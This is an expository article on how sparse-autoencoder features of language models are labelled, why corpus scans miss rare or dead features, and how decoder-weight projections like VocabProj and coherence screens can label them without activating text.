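# Labelling rare sparse-autoencoder features without searching a corpus for activating text

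## Sparse-autoencoder features and how they are usually labelled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. At each point in its computation, the language model holds a long list of numbers, and the SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, but training produces only a vector and an index number for each, so each one needs a label before anyone can use it. Dictionaries can contain millions of features, too many to label by hand. The usual procedure is to run a large text collection through the language model, record where each feature activates, and have a second language model summarise those passages. A feature that seldom or never activates in the collection leaves little or nothing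 to summarise, so researchers have looked for methods that use the feature's weights or its effect on the model's output.

### Inside the language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or sometimes only part of a single character. It turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d$ in the hundreds or thousands, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. Both parts add their result to the token's existing vector, and this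 running total is called the residual stream.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

The logits are scores, one per vocabulary token, and the second formula converts them into the probability $p_t$ that token $t$ comes next. Adding 1 to a token's logit while the others stay fixed multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Because layers add to the residual stream, a vector written early is still part of the sum when the model applies $W_U$, unless a later layer has cancelled it. Later layers can also use the vector in their own computations, so its final effect on the logits may differ considerably from the effect of applying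 $W_U$ to it directly.

Researchers first tried to label individual neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. SAEs are meant to recover those combinations.

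### What the encoder and the decoder do

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the vector of $d$ numbers that the model holds for one token at one place, for instance the residual stream after layer 10 or the output of that layer's MLP. In the notation of Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, the basic SAE computes

$$h(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}W_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = h(\mathbf{z})\,W_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

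Here $h(\mathbf{z})$ is a list of $m$ activations, one per feature, with $m$ much larger than $d$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $\mathbf{z}$. It is easier to see what happens by following a single feature $i$. Write $\mathbf{e}_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_i$ for its bias, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Then

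$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i h_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, and it determines when the feature fires. If $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i + b_i$ is 3, the activation is 3. If it is −1, the activation is zero and the feature does not fire. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction scaled by its activation, so an activation of 3 adds $3\mathbf{d}_i$.

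Training adjusts both matrices to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{z}) = \lVert\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert h(\mathbf{z})\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of activation, which pushes most activations to exactly zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations for each token. Either way, the result is very sparse. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) labels the features of SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active on a given token, although the dictionaries can have 131,000 entries or more.

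A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ substantially. The only measurement on the pages of *Towards Monosemanticity* comes from a comment by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, who trained his own SAE on another one-layer model. He reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two directions, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder direction has to separate the feature from others that resemble it, so it tilts away from them, while the decoder direction only has to approximate the direction the model itself uses. A method that starts from the decoder direction therefore gives evidence about what the feature writes, and only indirect evidence about what makes it fire.

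The SAE is trained to reproduce activations, and its training objective also leaves out the language model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the logits is then an independent check on an interpretation based on its activations.

### The standard pipeline

The labelling procedure was applied to neurons before it was applied to SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active, together with the activation at each token, and it proposed a short explanation. Given only that explanation, a second run of GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values, and most explanations scored poorly.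 A few months later, Bricken and colleagues applied the same idea to SAE features with Claude as the explainer, and the features scored much better than neurons.

Labels produced this way are activation-based labels, and the method is often called MaxAct, for "maximally activating". The open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 is a good example of current practice.

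Labelling begins with a corpus scan. The scan ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, an open text collection, through the language model in 256-token pieces and recorded every feature's activation at every token. A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. For most features, this rate is below 0.1%.

For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature fires. These can be the 40 strongest examples or a sample from the whole range of activation strengths, and the choice changes the label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the full range produced a wider description that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this description better predicted where the feature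 fires. For another feature, the strongest examples were plainly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample led the explainer to write a vague description about prepositions and articles that predicted almost nothing. On average, over more than 500 features, the wider sampling did better.

The examples then go to the explainer model, the language model that turns evidence about a feature into a short description. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They told it to act as a researcher looking for patterns in text and showed it each passage whole, with double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired and the activation strengths listed underneath. They asked for one concise description, ruled out lists of rival hypotheses, and included a few worked examples (in one, the bracketed phrases are all idioms, such as "over the moon"). Telling the model to reason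 step by step before answering made little difference to the quality of the labels and made labelling slower.

Last, the pipeline scores the description. The correlation test from 2023, known as simulation scoring, takes a lot of compute because the scoring model predicts a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues also object that it concentrates on passages where the feature is active, although a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so an overly broad label can score too well. They prefer to test whether the label distinguishes passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. In *detection*, a scoring model reads the label and a handful of passages and marks each one yes or no. Given a label about American football positions, for example, it should accept a passage about a tight end and reject one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens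 in the passages are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they fit the label.

A label can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. For example, the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right kind of word but didn't describe enough about the kind of sentence. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Fuzzing and detection are cheaper than simulation and seem to be no worse, though 81 labels is a small sample. All three tests need passages on which the feature is known to fire. The comparison of sampling methods used 100 such passages to score each feature, in addition to any the explainer needed.

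Many people encounter SAE labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where the labelling method uses less text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a scan of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. The explainer model then receives only the five sentences with the highest activations, as a list of tokens paired with numbers, much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Given what happened with the buffer feature, some of these labels are probably too narrow.

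### The input side and the output side

The pipeline so far covers only the input side of a feature, meaning what makes it fire. A feature also has an output side, meaning what it promotes in the model's predictions once it has fired. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model's text moved towards war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". Someone with only the activation-based label might amplify this feature to get more business prose, and instead shift the text towards war.

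OpenAI's summary of the original 2023 pipeline, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, acknowledges that the method explains a neuron purely as a function of the input text. It gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The label "fires on full stops" fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels causally, by intervening on neurons to see whether the model's handling of the labelled concept changed. It found little or no such effect, even for the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident. SAE features might well do better than these neurons from an old model, but the result shows that a label that scores well on inputs may not describe a neuron's effect on the output.

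The two sides sometimes agree. The clearest case in Bricken and colleagues is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Its decoder direction also raises the logits of Arabic characters. More generally, when Claude used activation-based labels to distinguish the tokens a feature promotes from random ones, it was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But this model had a single layer, so its features could affect the output almost only by acting directly on the logits. In a deep model, there may be dozens of layers between a feature and the output.

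Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next. Those places have little else in common, so the feature's activation-based label scored only 0.6 on detection, where a random label gets about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one whose effect on the text is easy to describe, whatever the pattern of its inputs. Across the features they tested in that layer, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores for describing the effect of an intervention. The relation is weak, but one would expect the opposite if some features were simply harder to describe than others.

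A feature's input side can be observed only when the feature fires, but anyone who has the weights can observe its output side without known activating text. They can calculate it from the decoder direction or use clamping, which means holding the feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs on ordinary prompts. A description based only on this evidence is an output-only label. It can be written even for a feature that has never fired in any scan. In the business-competition case, the output-only label would have been "war".

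## Why a corpus scan misses rare features

Suppose that a feature fires on a share $p$ of all tokens and that a corpus scan covers $T$ tokens. The scan will contain about $pT$ firings, so it takes about $k/p$ tokens to collect $k$ examples. If every token is an independent chance to fire, the probability that the feature stays silent for the whole scan is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

Neuronpedia's scan covers $T$ = 3.2 million tokens. For features that fire on one token in 10 million, $pT$ is 0.32, so about 73% ($e^{-0.32}$) look dead, and nearly all the others have just one or two examples. Finding twenty examples would take about 200 million tokens, more than 60 times the length of the scan.

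| Firing rate | Expected firings in 3.2 million tokens | Chance of complete silence | Tokens needed for 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 32 | practically zero | 2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.2 | 4% | 20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.32 | 73% | 200 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.032 | 97% | 2 billion |

A feature that fires once in a million tokens usually won't be counted as dead, but a scan may still find too few examples to label it. Neuronpedia's explainer model takes five sentences, and on the same assumptions 78% of these features will have fired fewer than five times. The formula $k/p$ gives only the average number of tokens needed to find $k$ examples. For a feature that fires once in ten million tokens, a scan of 200 million tokens finds fewer than 20 examples a little under half the time, and a 95% chance of finding 20 requires about 280 million.

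By the same formula, a feature with a firing rate of $3/T$ has about a 5% chance of never firing during the scan, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. If a feature never fires in Neuronpedia's scan, that is therefore good evidence that its rate is below roughly one in a million on that kind of text, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is one in 10 million or zero.

These estimates assume that firings are spread independently through the text, but they generally aren't. Documents stay on a subject, so a feature for a particular chemical might fire thirty times in one article and nowhere in the next hundred thousand. If firings come in bursts of $c$ on average, the scan contains about $pT/c$ bursts, and the chance that the feature never fires rises to about $e^{-pT/c}$. With bursts of ten (an invented but not extreme figure), the scan misses the feature that fires once in a million tokens 73%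 of the time instead of 4%. Collecting twenty examples from separate bursts takes 200 million tokens instead of 20 million. Twenty examples from a single burst are quicker to find but much less useful, because the explainer model can describe the article's format or its author's habits instead of the concept. Cutting the corpus into short sequences from many documents helps, since each sequence contains only part of a burst.

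### How rare features are in current dictionaries

If at most $K$ of a dictionary's $m$ features are active on each token, their average firing rate is at most $K/m$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's set of SAEs for seven of its own language models, includes dictionaries of 32,768 features with $K$ = 50 and of 131,072 features with $K$ = 100. Their average rates are at most 1 in 655 tokens and 1 in 1,311 tokens, respectively. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its average rate is at most 1 in 112,000, so a scan as long as Neuronpedia's would yield fewer than 30 firings for the average feature.

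Adding features while holding $K$ fixed must lower their average firing rate. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, shows the whole distribution of firing rates shifting down as the dictionary widens. A few very frequent features raise the average, so the typical feature fires less often than the average.

Paulo and colleagues scanned 10 million tokens and found that 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired no more than 200 times, or at most once every 50,000 tokens. Features in that SAE fire on average about once every 3,000 tokens. In a 16,000-feature SAE for the same model, only about 10% of features fired fewer than 200 times.

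Whether 200 firings are enough depends on the pipeline. Paulo and colleagues' comparison of sampling methods used 140 activating passages in all to label and score each feature. Finding that many for a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would take 1.4 billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues checked a few features much more thoroughly, using roughly 1,000 activations each, which would take 10 billion tokens for the same feature.

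### What researchers count as dead

The word "dead" comes from SAE training. When ReLU sets a feature's activation to zero, that feature's encoder gets no training signal, so ordinary training can't revive a feature that has stopped firing on every input. Researchers therefore track how many features are dead, but they use different cut-offs.

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the same cut-off and found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They then started each encoder direction as a copy of the matching decoder direction, and added a second objective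 that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4. The Qwen team also used the second objective and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

Llama Scope used a much shorter window of 100,000 tokens and considered about 10% inactive features satisfactory. It notes that these include very rare features as well as possible training failures. They must also include quite a few ordinary features, because a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not firing in that window, although Neuronpedia's scan would find about 32 examples of it.

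So the percentages can't be compared directly. A feature that fires on about 1 in 144,000 tokens has an even chance of looking dead in Llama Scope's window. The equivalent rate is about 1 in 4.6 million for Neuronpedia's scan and 1 in 14 million for the 10-million-token cut-off. The share of dead features also depends on the SAE. Using Neuronpedia's data, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs were dead, though they later got some of these to fire on prompts written for the purpose.

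### The choice of corpus

The value of $p$ depends on the corpus as well as the feature, and changing the corpus can change it a great deal. When Paulo and colleagues scanned RedPajama-v2 in pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature SAE never fired. With the Pile, an open collection that they consider closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%, and the share with fewer than 200 firings fell from 30% to 15%. At least 14% of the features, or about 18,000 in an average layer, therefore fired on the Pile but not on RedPajama-v2, although both are general-purpose collections.

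The length of the pieces also matters. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of the features never fired on RedPajama-v2. Neuronpedia's pieces are only 128 tokens long. Presumably some features fire only when the model has enough preceding text to recognise a situation, such as the later part of a long argument, so a scan in short pieces would miss them.

Outsiders often can't get the text that an SAE was trained on, which would be the obvious corpus to scan. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the training data is proprietary for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, which is public. Outsiders labelling a Gemma or Qwen dictionary have to scan a substitute corpus, and features for anything missing from it will look rare or dead.

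The choice of corpus seems to matter much less for features that do fire. Paulo and colleagues found median detection scores of 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile. A poorly matched corpus mainly reduces the number of features that get a label, which average scores don't show.

### Whether rare features are worth labelling

There are good reasons to think that many rare features are real rather than noise, and so worth labelling. Larger dictionaries have room for more specific concepts. In the 34-million-feature SAE of Templeton and colleagues, one feature's strongest activations are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while a feature in their 1-million-feature SAE responds to popular tourist attractions in general. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites the finding that even the largest SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods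 but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections, although Claude evidently had information about them. It also cites an estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary of a billion features.

Muhamed and colleagues tried to reach rare concepts without a very large dictionary. They started with an existing SAE with 16,384 features, trained on general web text for a small Gemma model. They used a seed of 9,200 tokens of physics writing to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general collection, then trained the SAE further on the retrieved text. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the full collection. For each SAE, they listed the ten tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most and checked how many of the words in physics papers appeared in at least one feature's list. The SAE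 trained on the retrieved text covered considerably more of the rare words, and the additional words were often physics terms.

This is decent evidence that the language model represents rare concepts and that an SAE can learn them when it sees enough relevant text. It is weaker evidence about the rare features of an ordinary SAE, because the extra training changed the dictionary. The coverage measure is also based only on the words a feature promotes, not on what makes it fire. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used the specialised SAEs to remove information about gender, which raised a profession classifier's accuracy on its worst-served group by 12.5%. That shows the features are useful, but gender is not a rare concept.

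Retrieval could also help with labelling, since a feature that is rare on the web may be common in physics papers. But retrieval needs seed text, and for an unlabelled feature nobody knows yet what that text should be about.

How often a feature fires is a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with deception, backdoors in code and the production of biological weapons. They warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can know about lies without lying. Still, someone auditing a model would care more about a feature that promotes deception in one conversation in a million than about one that fires on every comma.

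Other rare features are almost certainly artifacts of training. In the widest SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, most features belonged to an "ultralow density cluster" whose members fired very rarely and had no obvious interpretation. When Neel Nanda replicated the work, he found that these features had nearly identical encoder directions and that the shared direction was the same across random seeds. Their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random vectors.

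Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). These SAEs read the neurons of an MLP, and the features in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. According to the proposal, training never gave such a feature a decoder direction that helped the reconstruction. Every time the feature fired, training pushed its activation down, which shrank its weights on the other neurons towards zero. The weakly active neurons gave the encoder an almost constant input, so negative contributions from them acted as an extra negative bias and made the feature fire even less. All the failed features got this bias from the same neurons, so they ended up with the same encoder direction.

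The three researchers presented this explanation as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting, but it fits the odd combination of identical encoders and random decoders well. They said the penalty on total activation killed features before they became useful. TopK SAEs such as Qwen-Scope don't have that penalty, so they may have fewer features of this kind, though they can still have dead ones.

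Output-only labels are especially unreliable for these features. Even a random decoder direction promotes some tokens more than others, and an explainer model prompted to find a theme in the top fifty may well find one. The label probably describes noise if a rare feature's encoder direction is almost parallel to those of many other rare features, which takes little compute to check. Such features also tend to fire together on the same few passages, so even a long scan may give them misleadingly similar activation-based labels.

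One possible way to separate real features from artefacts is to train the SAE again and see which features come back. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs that differ in their random seeds. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on activations of the small language model Pythia 160M over the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order. In the first SAE, the features that fired most often had counterparts in all eight others, and those that fired least often had counterparts in none. But a significant number of the features without any counterpart fired more often than features that all nine SAEs shared.

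A counterpart in another training run is a good sign that a rare feature is real, but the lack of one is little evidence either way. If the model represents far more rare concepts than the dictionary can hold, each run will pick up a different selection of real ones. The number of features unique to one SAE fell slowly as the researchers added more seeds, as one would expect if other runs occasionally found the same concept. Longer training also made the SAEs agree more. Rare features get very little training, since one that fires on a token in 10 million would fire only about 800 times in 8 billion tokens. Some may be real concepts whose directions are still rough.

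### Label quality at different firing rates

Few studies have directly compared whether activation-based labels get worse as features get rarer, given enough examples. The available evidence suggests problems with frequent features. When Anthropic's researchers tried a different sparsity penalty, the resulting SAEs had features that were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a larger number of high-frequency features, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens.

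The most explicit study of interpretability by firing rate is *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules. The researchers asked a judge to pick out the one input on which a feature had not fired from a set that included four stretches on which it had, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They first tested features from a high-frequency band and found that almost none was clearly interpretable. They then sampled 150 lower-frequency features, between the 20th and 60th percentiles, of which 141 had suitable activity. For 61 of these, the judge did significantly better than chance. The sample leaves out the least frequent fifth of the dictionary, and results from a model of biological molecules may not apply to language models.

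For language models, the evidence is indirect. Paulo and colleagues found that labels score higher for SAEs with more features, whose features tend to fire less often. Gao and colleagues described features of GPT-2 small with simple word patterns, such as a phrase with one slot left open. They built each pattern from up to 16 activations and tested it on up to 16 more. The patterns generally worked best for SAEs with many features and few active at once. Both results suggest that rarer features are often more specific and so easier to describe. But the averages include only features for which the scan found enough activating text to write and score a label.

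Explanations of rare features may also get scores that are too high. Gao and colleagues cite a case from the 2023 work on neurons where a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every use of "stop" still scores well. They expect this kind of error to get worse as features become sparser and more specific.

Suppose, for example, that "stop" is one token in 10,000 and that the feature fires on one token in a million, always on "stop". The label "the word 'stop'" is then wrong 99 times for every time it is right. A detection test with 100 activating passages and 100 random ones would hardly detect these errors. The label correctly accepts all the activating passages, and the 100 random passages, at 32 tokens each, contain "stop" an average of 0.32 times in total. The label would get almost the same score if the feature fired on half of all uses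 of "stop", in which case the label would be a reasonable description.

Paulo and colleagues recognise this weakness of random passages and suggest a harder test, in which the counterexamples come from features with similar decoder directions. A label for "don't stop" would then have to exclude other uses of the word. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of existing labels did not distinguish between such features.

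## Labelling a feature from its decoder weights

The simplest way to turn a decoder direction into a label is VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection. It treats the direction as if it were the output of the model's last layer and computes which tokens the model would predict from it. This takes a single matrix multiplication and doesn't require any text or running the language model.

### From a vector to a label

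Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who named the method, take the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of feature $i$, apply the model's final layer normalisation and multiply by the unembedding matrix:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

They then take the 50 tokens with the highest scores, which the feature should promote, and the 50 with the lowest, which it should suppress. They give both lists to an explainer model, which was GPT-4o mini in their experiments.

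A model with two-dimensional vectors and four tokens illustrates the arithmetic. Gemma and Llama models normalise a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplying each entry by a learned number called a gain. If both gains are 1 and the decoder direction is (0.7, 0.1), the mean of the squares is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25, so the root mean square is 0.5 and the normalised direction is (1.4, 0.2).

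| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ice | (2, 1) | 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.0 |
| frozen | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.2 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| oven | (−1, 2) | −1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = −1.0 |

With "ice" and "frozen" at the top and "oven" at the bottom, an explainer model would presumably write a label about cold. Dividing by 0.5 doubled every score without changing the order, but the gains can change it. With gains of 0.2 and 3, "oven" would move up to second place.

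The scores don't predict how far the logits will move, because in a real run the model normalises the whole residual stream, of which the feature is a small part. If the feature fires with an activation of 5 and the stream's root mean square is 10, the feature adds (3.5, 0.5) to the stream. Normalisation reduces this to (0.35, 0.05), which raises the logit of "ice" by about 0.75 instead of 3.0. The order of the tokens stays the same, which is why VocabProj uses only the ranking.

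Gur-Arieh and colleagues told the explainer model that some tokens might be noise, such as stray symbols or programming jargon, and that it should ignore any mixture of languages. They asked for one specific sentence about the theme that the most relevant tokens share. The prompt doesn't give the model the option to answer that a list has no theme, so even an incoherent list gets a confident label. They also didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, so a label can name something that the feature makes less likely.

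A blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature's strongest inputs include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and its top output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to fire on events and promote words for when they happen, as in "election year". The VocabProj label correctly mentions units of time, but it also includes the explainer model's guess that the feature probably has to do with scheduling or planning events.

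The projection is older than SAEs. In a 2020 post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied a model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Researchers call this the logit lens. Geva and colleagues applied the idea to MLP weights in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) and a follow-up in 2022. Each MLP neuron has a key vector, which determines when it fires, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues argued that the value vectors promote particular concepts in the model's vocabulary.

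In an SAE feature, the encoder direction acts as the key and the decoder direction as the value. By 2024, researchers had applied the logit lens to SAE features in GPT-2 small and found many that promote a recognisable group of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing" or girls' names.

### The choice of direction and matrix

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Either can be read through the language model's unembedding matrix or its embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds the vector that each input token starts with, so there are four possible readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them with the input test, which checks whether sentences written to fit a label make the feature fire more than unrelated sentences do.

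A first test on a small sample compared four ways of labelling a feature, each pairing its decoder or encoder direction with the embedding or unembedding matrix. For 64 features from Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of labels passed using the decoder with the unembedding matrix, 20% using the decoder with the embedding matrix, 16% using the encoder with the embedding matrix, and 14% using the encoder with the unembedding matrix. The 95% intervals overlap even for the best method (17% to 39%) and the worst (6% to 25%). For 24 features from GPT-2 small, all four methods scored between 21% and 29%.

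They settled on the decoder direction and compared the two matrices again on more features. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Model | Features | Decoder with unembedding | Decoder with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 260 | 0.41 (0.35–0.47) | 0.37 (0.31–0.43) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 320 | 0.14 (0.11–0.19) | 0.12 (0.08–0.16) |
| GPT-2 small | 120 | 0.20 (0.13–0.28) | 0.13 (0.08–0.21) |

The unembedding matrix scored higher in all three models, but every pair of intervals overlaps. The gap for Gemma 2 is odd because that model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so any real difference would have to come from the normalisation or some other processing step. The gap may also just be chance. These figures are noisy, since the same reading of Llama features scored 0.27 on the small sample and 0.14 on the larger one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only the input test here,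 so the comparison doesn't show which reading best describes a feature's effect on the output, which is what VocabProj is for.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, keep a reading that did poorly in that comparison, the encoder direction with the embedding matrix. With $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the encoder direction, they calculate

$$\mathbf{l}_E = W_E\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

alongside the usual decoder reading. In the early layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding, so the tokens with the highest scores in $\mathbf{l}_E$ should be the ones that trigger the feature.

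In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder reading often produces a coherent list of tokens, and the decoder reading almost never does. The encoder reading quickly gets worse and is almost useless after the first third of the model, while the decoder reading improves steadily up to the last layer. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of features have a coherent list under either reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged over features from all layers, which would hide a pattern like this.

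In Gemma 2, the two readings are similar at every depth, as expected when the two token matrices are identical and a feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between these directions in Gemma 2 9B, dropping to about 0.55 in the early layers. In Llama, the similarity was much lower throughout.

For a Llama feature in layer 3, the encoder reading is therefore the better starting point, and the label should begin with "fires on" instead of "promotes". The label will often be too broad, because the embedding matrix contains single tokens without context. If a feature fires on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop", the encoder reading would most likely return just "stop". Liu and Deng present the encoder reading as a prediction. They checked that its token lists are coherent, but they don't report running the listed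 tokens through the model to see whether the features fire.

### Screening out incoherent lists

An explainer model will find a theme in almost anything, so it helps to check first whether a token list actually has one. Liu and Deng designed a screen that does this without a language model. They started with 23 candidate measures and kept three that overlapped only moderately.

- **Spelling similarity** compares the top ten tokens in pairs. The score for a pair is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "http" and "https" differ by one edit, so they score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The measure is the average over all 45 pairs.
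- **Embedding similarity** is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- **Top-100 entropy** measures how evenly the scores are spread. Liu and Deng convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1, with the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, and calculate $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. An even spread over $n$ tokens gives $\ln n$, so the maximum is $\ln 100$, or about 4.605.

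A feature passes if both similarities are high and the entropy is low. Liu and Deng call such features semantic. None of the measures has a natural cut-off, so they took the median of each one in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and applied those three numbers to every other layer. These are the results for the decoder reading:

| Model | Layer that set the cut-offs | Spelling, at least | Embedding, at least | Entropy, at most | Mean share passing |
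|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.61 | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.55 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.91 | 20.8% |

The percentages in the last column depend on the cut-offs, so they don't show that a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 are meaningful. Each cut-off is a median, so half the features in the chosen layer pass each test, and at most half can pass all three. If the tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all three. Liu and Deng also tried other cut-offs. For Gemma 2 9B, the mean share passing was 50.5% with looser cut-offs at the 25th percentile and 10.0% with stricter ones at the 75th.

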